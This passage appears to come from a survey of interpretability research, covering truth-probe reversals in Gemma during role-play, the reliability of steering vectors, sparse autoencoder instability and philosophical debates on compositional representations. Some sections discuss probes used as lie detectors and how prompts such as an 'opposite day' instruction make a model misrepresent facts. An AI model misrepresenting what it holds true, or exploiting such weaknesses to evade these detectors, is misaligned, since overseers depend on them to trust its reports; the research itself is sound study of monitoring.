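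In a preliminary test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of questions with wrong answers. The margin on held-out questions shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, which suggests that the probe had been tracking the answer the model was expected to give. The researchers refitted the probe with opposite-day prompts in the training data, so that it had to favour the correct answer even when the model would give the wrong one.

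The refitted direction still reversed in two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed them as if it had. The margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic and stayed roughly the same for generic questions. The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about its consciousness, but was still 95.0% on general facts.

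Several variations help to explain the effect:

- A conversation about consciousness that Gemma had produced itself gave similar results.
- In a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and one denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side.
- Science fiction stories had much less effect. A story about a civilization inside the sun changed very little, and one about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed somewhat more.
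- When the chakras conversation ended with the model criticizing its own earlier answers, the margin partly recovered but stayed negative.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, but with a different direction. They fitted it to predict, from the model's state just before the answer, whether the answer should be "yes". Without a preceding conversation, steering along it made "yes" more likely, as intended. It did the same after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "yes" less likely. Testing the direction only after the consciousness conversation would have missed this reversal. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether the factuality direction itself influences the model's answers, since the direction they steered with comes from a different position in the text.

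### What reversed?

The simpler explanation is that the direction still stands for "true" and the model now classifies claims about chakras differently. If the direction's meaning had changed instead, it would have to mean "true" for questions about sound and "false" for questions about chakras, because generic questions kept their positive margin in the same conversations. On the simpler explanation, the model would be misrepresenting the facts about chakras by Harding's criteria, even though the representation is stable, but a lie detector would fail on either explanation.

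Alternatively, the probe may never have tracked factuality, like the early truth probes that failed on negations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) traced that failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities and tested them on negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences and almost always wrong on negated ones. These probes had mostly learned a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not". In the middle layers, the same training produced a direction that worked for both kinds of sentence.

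Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model whether a statement is correct changes the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular in some layers.

The reversal in Gemma appeared in every layer where factuality could be read reliably, so a superficial feature of the early layers probably doesn't explain it. The opposite-day refit also makes it unlikely that the probe tracked the answer the model was about to give. The probe could still have tracked what the speaker takes to be true, because someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers.

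Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation in which the model represents the view of whatever role it is playing. This would explain why the margin follows the two sides of an argument, why it makes little difference who wrote the conversation, and why a story, whose claims the model does not take as its own, has less effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes related earlier work that found linear representations of both a model's own beliefs and other people's. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that one harmless instruction to adopt a viewpoint reorganizes many representations at once, in a direction that matches the corresponding ideology.

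The role explanation fits these results best, but it rests on a handful of conversations, and a real change in what the model takes to be true would look much the same. One could separate the two by looking for another direction that preserves the assistant's usual view while the model plays a character who denies it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) sets up a similar test. It defines a model's "default belief" as the answer its helpful assistant persona gives consistently across five samples when it has no incentive to lie, then checks whether probes can recover that belief during role-play. If a probe could, this would show that the model still had the information, even if Gemma's factuality direction had changed.

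*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a sentence is negated. In the conversations, however, the 27-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma showed clear reversals, while the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. The smallest model may be too weak to follow a long conversation.

The position of a false statement also matters. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but less well when the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed closing instruction to think about truths and lies in the conversation improved the results significantly.

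### An argument that directions must be fixed

By contrast, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that transformers need representations that are the same in every context. An attention head's value and output matrices are linear, as is the final step that computes the logits, and the weights of these parts are the same for every input. They argue that any feature the model reads through these parts must therefore lie in a subspace that doesn't depend on context.

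The proof is short. Let h(c) be the state in context c, and let f(c) be the value of some feature, such as whether the text is about France. Suppose that one fixed list of weights w recovers the feature in every context:

w · h(c) = g(f(c))

Here g turns the feature's value into a number. If two contexts c₁ and c₂ have the same value of the feature, then

w · (h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0

The two states can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to w. This readout uses only the component along w, and w is the same in all contexts.

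The conclusion follows, but the theorem assumes most of the stability, because the definition of a feature already requires a single readout that works everywhere. We therefore can't use the theorem to tell which properties have such a readout. In the toy model where x changes sign, the output weights are always (2, 2), and they recover "which verb to write" in every context. No fixed weights recover the subject's number both with and without the instruction. Similarly, Gemma might have a fixed readout for "what the current speaker holds to be true" but none for "true".

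The argument also does not cover the nonlinear parts of a transformer. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features may not be invariant if they work through nonlinear gating, such as the comparison of queries and keys that determines where a head attends. Such gating could make later layers use the same direction differently after an instruction.

Their experiments do support stability over a narrower range. They used the model's state for a word like "France" as a direction and checked whether it picked out phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower", with no further training. In LLaMA3-8B, the best attention head identified the right country out of five 83% of the time and the right emotion out of six 52% of the time. However, these descriptions are short and contain nothing that should change how the model represents France.

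### Concepts that move

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, look for stability in the relations between concepts instead of in the concepts' own vectors. They studied 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, none of which had been trained to follow instructions. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and in five others that directed attention to, for example, a word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The displacement of a word is

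displacement = state in the new prompt − state in the neutral prompt

Context moved different words in different directions. The main direction of variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of the total variation in these displacements. The movements still followed some patterns. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and concrete words varied less in the direction of their movement than abstract ones, though both correlations were modest.

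The pattern of movement was partly the same in different models. Hu and colleagues measured which words moved alike in Qwen2.5-7B and used those similarities to predict movements in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models. If "hammer" moved much like "spade" in Qwen, they would predict the movement of "hammer" in Llama largely from that of "spade" in Llama. The predictions for held-out words were clearly better than those from shuffled similarities.

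Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts keep stable relations to one another but move flexibly with context. Their evidence for shared relations mostly compares different models in the same context. These comparisons don't show that one model keeps the same relations when the context changes, or that the model uses those relations.

A probe can be unreliable even when the relations between states are perfectly stable. Suppose the states for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 2) and (2, 1) in one context and (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) in another. Their dot product is 4 both times, so their relation hasn't changed, but a probe with the direction (1, 1) gives 3 for both words in the first context and −3 in the second. A probe's output can also stay the same when a state's direction changes a lot. For example, a probe that reads only the first number gives 1 for both (1, 0) and (1, 5).

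The invariant subspaces of Saurez and colleagues are compatible with the moving concepts of Hu and colleagues, because a state can move a long way without changing along the one direction that a later step reads. Neither result conflicts with the reversals in Gemma, unless someone claims that factuality itself has a single linear readout across a range of inputs that includes role-play. The directions that Lampinen and colleagues tested don't provide such a readout, though another direction might.

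### Steering one input at a time

A steering vector can work well on average and still have the opposite of its intended effect on many inputs. If it raises the desired answer's score by 3 on two inputs and lowers it by 1 on a third, the average score rises by about 1.7.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to the unreliability of steering vectors in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and behaviours on two chat models. For each set, the steering vector was the average difference between the model's internal states with the desired answer and those with the other answer. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. It also often worked better when the desired answer had one label ("A" or "B") than when it had the other, even though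 the researchers had balanced the labels in the training data. When they changed the prompt, the vectors usually still worked, but less well on average. The vectors worked best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a problem because steering is meant to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 of these behaviours. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Vectors trained with different kinds of prompts were about equally effective, although some were almost perpendicular to each other. Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar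 directions.

Suppose, for example, that two training pairs give the differences (5, 1) and (−1, 1). Their average is (2, 1), and its dot product with the second difference is −2 + 1 = −1, so adding the average pushes an input like those in the second pair slightly away from the desired behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models from three families and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

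SNR = (distance between the two group averages)² / (total variance of group 1 + total variance of group 2)

The ratio compares states with the desired answer to states without it. It is the squared distance between the two groups' averages, divided by the sum of their total variances. If the averages are 4 apart and each group has a total variance of 2, the ratio is 16 / 4 = 4. If each variance rises to 8, the ratio falls to 16 / 16 = 1. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering worked. In artificial data with a known true direction, it also closely tracked how well the average difference between the groups recovered that direction.

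This gives researchers an easy check before they use a vector, but the evidence is only correlational. The ratio also measures only the states, not how later layers use them. In the toy model whose later layers reverse their use of x, plural and singular subjects are just as well separated, but steering has the opposite effect.

Even if steering along a direction works consistently, the model may not normally use that direction. Shih and colleagues examined one vector that made Qwen put verbs in the past tense and another that made Llama translate into Spanish. The vectors were, respectively, 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference in the model's state between prompts that demonstrated the task and prompts that didn't. When scaled down to the size of that difference, they had almost no effect.

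### Different algorithms for different inputs

A representation that is unstable across all inputs may still be stable within groups of them. For example, a network might solve a task one way on some inputs and another way on the rest. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over all inputs would hide this. Suppose an algorithm correctly describes a network on 80% of inputs, and swaps succeed only when both the base and the source are among them. Then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of swaps succeed, and the algorithm seems to fit moderately well on all inputs, although it is exactly right on most of them.

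Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a method for such cases. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. One candidate algorithm adds the first two numbers before the third:

P = X + Y, output = P + Z

Others add a different pair first, or keep one number separate until the end. In the first four layers, the researchers could locate X, Y and Z separately, and by layer 11 only the complete sum was left. In the layers between, each partial description was accurate for only some swaps.

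A combined causal model assigns each input to one of several algorithms. Inputs that fit none of them go to a trivial model, which computes the answer in one step and says nothing about how. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs outside the trivial model the strength of the explanation:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model / all inputs)

Strength usually trades off against faithfulness, which they measure with IIA. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and a strength of 0. Their method sets a minimum IIA and greedily looks for the largest groups of inputs on which some algorithm reaches it.

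Combined models explained more inputs at high levels of faithfulness. The difference was clearest on a second task, in which GPT-2 evaluated logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When the required IIA was 100%, the individual algorithms in one comparison covered at most half of the inputs, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. At a required IIA of 80%, single algorithms covered all the inputs.

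Some of this improvement comes from the method's flexibility, because it assigns inputs to algorithms after seeing which swaps succeed and scores each algorithm only on swaps within its own group. With enough algorithms and small enough groups, almost any network would look well explained. A simple rule for assigning inputs to groups, such as "the network adds X and Y first when X is small", would be much better evidence, because researchers could test it on inputs not used to form the groups.

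## Stability across training runs and methods of analysis

A direction can play the same role in every test sentence and still depend on how a researcher found it. If repeating the analysis from a different random starting point gives different directions, the directions reflect the analysis as well as the model.

Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable if only one setting of them fits the data. Often several settings fit equally well, and together they form an equivalence class. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, describe the same temperatures equally well. The claim that 20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C fails in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 68 and 50, but the claim that it warmed up twice as much today as yesterday holds on both scales. For a neural network, the equivalence class contains every explanation that passes the same tests, and the safest claims are those that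 hold for all of them.

### Different vectors, identical predictions

The last step of a transformer gives the simplest example. The logit of a token is the dot product of a context vector f, which is the final state, and the token's output vector g. Take any invertible matrix M, replace every f with Mf, and replace every g with M⁻ᵀg, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M's transpose. Then

(Mf)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀg) = fᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀg = fᵀg

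Every logit stays the same, so every prediction does too. Adding one fixed vector to all the output vectors also leaves the predictions unchanged, because it shifts all the logits in a context by the same amount.

Suppose the context vector is (n, t), where n is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and t is 1 for present tense and −1 for past. Let M turn (n, t) into (n + t, t). The matching change to an output vector turns (p, q) into (p, q − p).

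| Vector | Original model | Transformed model |
|---|---|---|
| Context: plural, present | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Context: plural, past | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Output: "are" | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Output: "were" | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |

In the plural present context, "are" has a logit of 2 and "were" a logit of 0 in both models. But the first coordinate no longer stands for number, since it is 0 for plural subjects in the past and for singular subjects in the present. The two context vectors, which were at right angles, are now about 117 degrees apart. Claims about single coordinates, lengths and angles therefore don't hold after the change. A linear probe can still read the same information, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first still gives n. Parallel differences between context vectors also stay parallel.

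Ablation needs more care, because the same procedure has a side effect in one model and not in the other, although both always predict the same words. In the original model, removing the component along the number direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), which erases number and leaves tense unchanged. In the transformed model, the probe for number is (1, −1), and removing the component along it turns (2, 1) into (1.5, 1.5). Number is now 0, but tense has risen from 1 to 1.5. Measuring number along (1, −1) but subtracting it along (1, 0) avoids this side effect and gives (1, 1).

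### What the predictions do settle

If two models have vectors of the same length and give identical probabilities in every context, their context vectors can differ only by multiplication by such an invertible matrix, provided that a condition called "diversity" holds. Diversity means that the context vectors, and the differences between output vectors, both span the whole space. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues published this result in 2021, and *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) builds on it.

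Marconato and colleagues drop both the diversity condition and the equal-length condition. Without these conditions, the matrix relates only the parts of the vectors that affect the dot products, and the rest can differ arbitrarily, even nonlinearly. They then show that some linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. One example is that a linear probe on the state after a text can recover the model's answer to "Is the text written in English?" before anyone asks the question. This property holds in all or none of the models if it lies in the part of the vectors that affects the predictions.

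Parallel output vectors show how a geometric fact can correspond to a fact about predictions. Within the part that matters, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when, in every context,

log [p(easy) / p(easiest)] = β · log [p(lucky) / p(luckiest)]

for some fixed β other than 0. Outside that part, nothing in the theory keeps the steps parallel. Yet researchers regularly see parallel steps in plots of the whole space, so Marconato and colleagues suspect that the architecture, the training method or a diversity condition that happens to hold narrows down which models people get in practice.

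These theorems cover only the final state, and they require two models to assign identical probabilities, which separately trained language models never do. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that even when two models are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between probability distributions, there may be no linear map that even approximately relates their context vectors.

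For example, suppose one model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and another gives them 0.999, 0.0001 and 0.0009. The divergence is less than 0.002, but the logit difference between the second and third tokens is about 2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second. The geometry of the representations depends on these differences between unlikely tokens, which barely affect the divergence. Nielsen and colleagues similarly found that some image classifiers performed about equally well but had quite different representations. They also defined a stricter distance between distributions that, when small, guarantees similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure.

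Stronger assumptions can also shrink the equivalence class. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues imagine a model that predicts from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants its prediction depends on gender. If the model's behaviour is log-linear in its concepts, learning to predict that behaviour recovers gender and occupation only up to an affine map (an invertible matrix plus a shift). Goyal and colleagues also assume that for each concept, some pair of behaviours differs in that concept alone. Male and female accountants differ only in gender, so gender must get its own axis. With such a pair for every concept, the concepts are fixed up to order and scale. In artificial data with two concepts and linear mixing, the learned axes had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones,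 compared with 0.76 and 0.60 for two methods without the assumption. Nobody can check the assumption directly in a real language model.

### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

Sparse autoencoders also rely on an assumption, which is that each state combines only a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. If this assumption were enough to identify the model's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same states with different random starting weights (different seeds) should find the same entries.

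Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of 32,768 entries and the same training data in the same order. Each entry has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which writes it back. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1), once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted an entry as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. In Pythia-160M, 42% of entries were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries, 30% were.

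Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these entries looked meaningful, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space of states, not a list of the features the model actually uses.

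Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that researchers can measure consistency and improve it. Their score also pairs the entries one to one, but it averages the similarities instead of applying a threshold:

consistency = sum of |cosine similarity| over all pairs / number of pairs

TopK autoencoders, which allow a fixed number of active entries per state, scored highest, at about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. This score is the average similarity between paired entries, which can differ from the share of entries that recur. If six of ten pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and four have 0.6, the average is 0.81, but only 60% pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Common entries were much more consistent than rare ones,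 with average similarities of 0.964 in the most frequent group and 0.514 in the rarest.

They support their case with a theorem that the dictionary is unique, up to the order and scale of its entries, if every state is an exact combination of at most k entries, no two such combinations give the same state, and the data are varied enough. The guarantee requires 940,800 suitable examples for 16 entries with 3 active at a time, and a number with more than 300 digits for 16,384 entries with 64 active. Fewer may be enough in practice, since an artificial test of the smaller case recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly (0.97) from 50,000 examples. But autoencoders trained on language models don't reconstruct states exactly, so the theorem explains why they could be consistent but doesn't guarantee that they will be.

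The largest of these studies, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. It counted an entry as reappearing if any entry in another run had a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7.

| Study | Dictionary | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 entries | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | 42% of entries |
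| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 entries | Same rule | 30% of entries |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 entries | Average decoder similarity of one-to-one pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 entries | Any decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | An average entry reappears in 75% of runs |

Individual entries varied widely around that average, with about 52% reappearing in at least 95% of the runs and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable entries mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. The unstable entries also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation rather than to phrases or topics.

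The unstable entries differed from run to run, but they spanned largely the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Many different sets of directions describe a plane equally well, and each run produced a different set. This is the same ambiguity as with the invertible matrix, but limited to a small subspace. It may not explain every unstable entry in GPT-2.

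Stability across seeds is good evidence against one kind of artefact, entries that seem meaningful even though the model has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few entries were stable, although automatic labelling still gave many of them plausible descriptions. But all 96 autoencoders used the same method and training data, so comparing seeds can't reveal a bias they all share.

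### Dictionaries of different sizes

Dictionary training may well be biased towards entries that combine features. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary can use six entries, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have an entry for each of the nine combinations, so that only one is active. Since training rewards few active entries, dictionaries trained from every seed might contain a "blue square" entry even though the model never uses that combination as a unit.

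Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for similar effects by varying dictionary size instead of the seed. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). To test completeness, they inserted entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and no entry in a 768-entry dictionary closely matched it.

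Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first to test whether its entries were atomic. An entry for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. The second autoencoder's parts explained about 55% of the variation among the original directions, so the original entries are far from being pure combinations of them. The decomposition also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the parts. Both autoencoders are trained to keep few entries active, and someone could train a third on the second's output. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task.

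### Many circuits in one small network

The trouble isn't specific to autoencoders. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a search through nearly every explanation of some very small networks. In one example, the network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies:

- They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is gone, and then assigned a logic gate such as AND or OR to each unit. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.
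- They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

Unlike the triviality theorem for causal abstraction, these results don't depend on an elaborate alignment map. Part of the ambiguity comes from treating every unit as a yes-or-no gate. For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs has the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on", but the unit actually carries the sum.

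XOR also has only four possible inputs, too few to rule out many explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run such a search on a language model, so we don't know how many explanations one would have, but there is no evidence that size alone solves the problem.

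### Comparing networks without explaining them

If writing down the one correct algorithm is too much to ask, it may still be possible to tell whether two networks use the same one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a test called congruity:

1. Make variants of networks A and B by changing parts that don't matter for the task.
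2. Check whether one variant of A has internal states more like those of another variant of A than like those of a variant of B. Similarity here means how well a linear map turns one set of states into the other.
3. Do the same with A and B exchanged, and repeat many times.

If p is the share of comparisons in which the variants of the same network are closer, then

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

A score of 1 means the comparison distinguishes the two networks no better than chance, and a score of 0 means it always gives the same result.

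Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on transformers they had programmed by hand. These transformers check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, using one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and two count them. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects broad similarities between algorithms. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia use different circuits for indirect object identification. On this task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. If these findings hold up, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the result to the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

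The test is still subject to some of the ambiguity it is meant to avoid. Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to know which parts of GPT-2 and Pythia they could change, and other circuits might fit just as well. Two networks could also run the same algorithm using representations that no linear map relates, and congruity would then wrongly classify them as different.

### Blocks that keep their causal meaning

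The reproducible subspaces in GPT-2 suggest treating groups of coordinates, rather than single coordinates, as the unit of analysis. Karim Zaghw, Wieland Brendel and Patrik Reizinger work out when this is safe in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* They assume that each concept depends on its own block of coordinates and that researchers intervene only on whole blocks. They prove that any invertible change within a block, even a nonlinear one, preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks, as does any reordering of coordinates that keeps track of which ones belong to which concept. Every other invertible change breaks at least one of these abstractions.

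In the model with number and tense, a change of coordinates can break an intervention that sets one coordinate to a fixed value. In the original coordinates (n, t), making the subject singular means setting the first coordinate to −1. After the change to (n + t, t), it means setting the first coordinate to t − 1, which depends on the current tense. If number and tense form a single block, the change happens inside the block and causes no problem, but the researcher then has to set both at once.

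A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular concept. Suppose the concept is the XOR of two binary coordinates, and the change flips both whenever a coordinate in another block is 1. The flips cancel, so the concept is unaffected. The theorem only describes which changes preserve every concept that could be built on the blocks.

The theorem also takes the blocks as given. The unstable entries in GPT-2 span a region with an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, which is far too large to be one concept. Someone would still have to divide it into blocks, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to do so.

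### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian equations, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues give this as an example of rival accounts that coexist without harm. They also describe a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps predict and control the network.

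Many claims about language models don't require a unique description of the model's internal representations. For example, a researcher can show that a model uses the subject's number to choose a verb without finding a unique coordinate for number, as long as every acceptable description agrees on how changing the number affects the verb and everything else of interest. A claim that a model has exactly 16,384 features, or that "Einstein" is one of its basic units, does require uniqueness, and the evidence from autoencoders is against uniqueness.

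If explanations fit past tests equally well but predict different results in a case that matters, researchers need to test them further. For example, if toxicity and mentions of a demographic group always occur together in a test set, the tests can't show which one makes a model refuse, so researchers also have to try prompts that contain only one of them.

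## What it means for a vector to have parts that do causal work

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans described two explanations of language understanding that fit the same behaviour. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is tall" and "is bald", which combine to form a hundred sentences. One speaker has a hundred separate dispositions, each connecting one sentence with its meaning. The other has a reusable state for each name and each predicate, twenty in all, and a rule for combining them. Both speakers understand every sentence, so we can't tell them apart by talking to them.

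We could tell the two speakers apart by how they lose and gain abilities. If the speaker with reusable states loses the one for "John", all ten sentences about John become meaningless to that speaker, and the other ninety are unaffected. The speaker with separate dispositions can stop understanding "John is tall" and still understand "John is bald". From the sentence "Sue is tall", the speaker with reusable states can pick up a new name and immediately understand nine more sentences about Sue, while the other speaker has to learn those nine one by one.

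The same question arises for a transformer. A vector that represents "John is tall" might have one part for John and another for being tall, or the model might use the whole vector as a single code for that sentence.

### A common cause for ten sentences

The philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a condition on mechanisms, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies that condition to language models. When several of a system's transitions from input to output follow a common pattern, Davies asks whether the system contains "a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". In Evans's example language, the speaker with reusable states has one such factor for each word, and each factor helps to explain ten sentences.

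This gives a test for a network. Ablating the part for "John" should affect exactly the ten sentences that contain "John". Ablating "John" and "is tall" together should affect 19, because the two words share one sentence. Smaller ablations are also needed, because a network could store ten separate dispositions about John side by side, and a single large ablation could remove them all at once. In that case, smaller ablations in the same place would affect only some of the ten sentences, whereas damage to a reusable state should weaken all ten. The earlier cautions about ablation also apply, because a backup could hide the effect and overlapping directions could spread it to other sentences.

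Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his requirements. He required all inputs about the same thing to share an internal property that sends them to the same mechanism, but a network's pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar inputs have nearby vectors, and she considers this enough for the network to process them in the same way. A simpler reply is available if the shared property can be a reading along a direction, because two vectors can have the same reading even when they are far apart.

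Budding cites a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in a model's MLP layers, as preliminary evidence that language models have common causal factors. In her example, an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location in the model from Paris to Berlin. The model then also gives the new location when the prompt is paraphrased, and mentions the Brandenburg Gate when describing the walk to the tower. This suggests that many sentences about one fact have a common cause, but the whole fact could still be the smallest causal unit. To pass Evans's test, the model would need a part that represents the Eiffel Tower and also affects answers about the tower's height, age and designer.

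### The argument from systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the pattern of human abilities already shows that minds use reusable parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reconstruct the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and vice versa. This property is called systematicity.
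2. It is a basic fact about minds and not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. A system of symbols explains it. To represent "John loves Mary", the system needs a symbol for each person, a symbol for loving and a way to arrange them. It needs nothing more for "Mary loves John".
4. The theory that the mind is a neural network doesn't explain it, because some networks can represent both sentences and others only one.
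5. The mind therefore uses representations with parts, and processes that are sensitive to the arrangement of those parts. A neural network is at best the machinery that implements them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't deny that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list may well be the most efficient way to store this language, but if every speaker turned out to know all four sentences, the list would not explain why nobody knows only three.

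Symbol systems don't strictly guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) recounts an objection by Kenneth Aizawa, who described a machine that builds sentences from symbols but is programmed so that it can write "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that such systems are possible, but point out that someone has to add a special rule to exclude the second sentence, while ordinary symbol systems are systematic by default. This reply seems reasonable, but it turns the third step into a claim about which theory is simpler.

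The argument is also about what a type of system guarantees. A particular trained transformer may have reusable parts even if nothing about transformers guarantees them, and researchers can look for those parts experimentally.

### Binding names to roles

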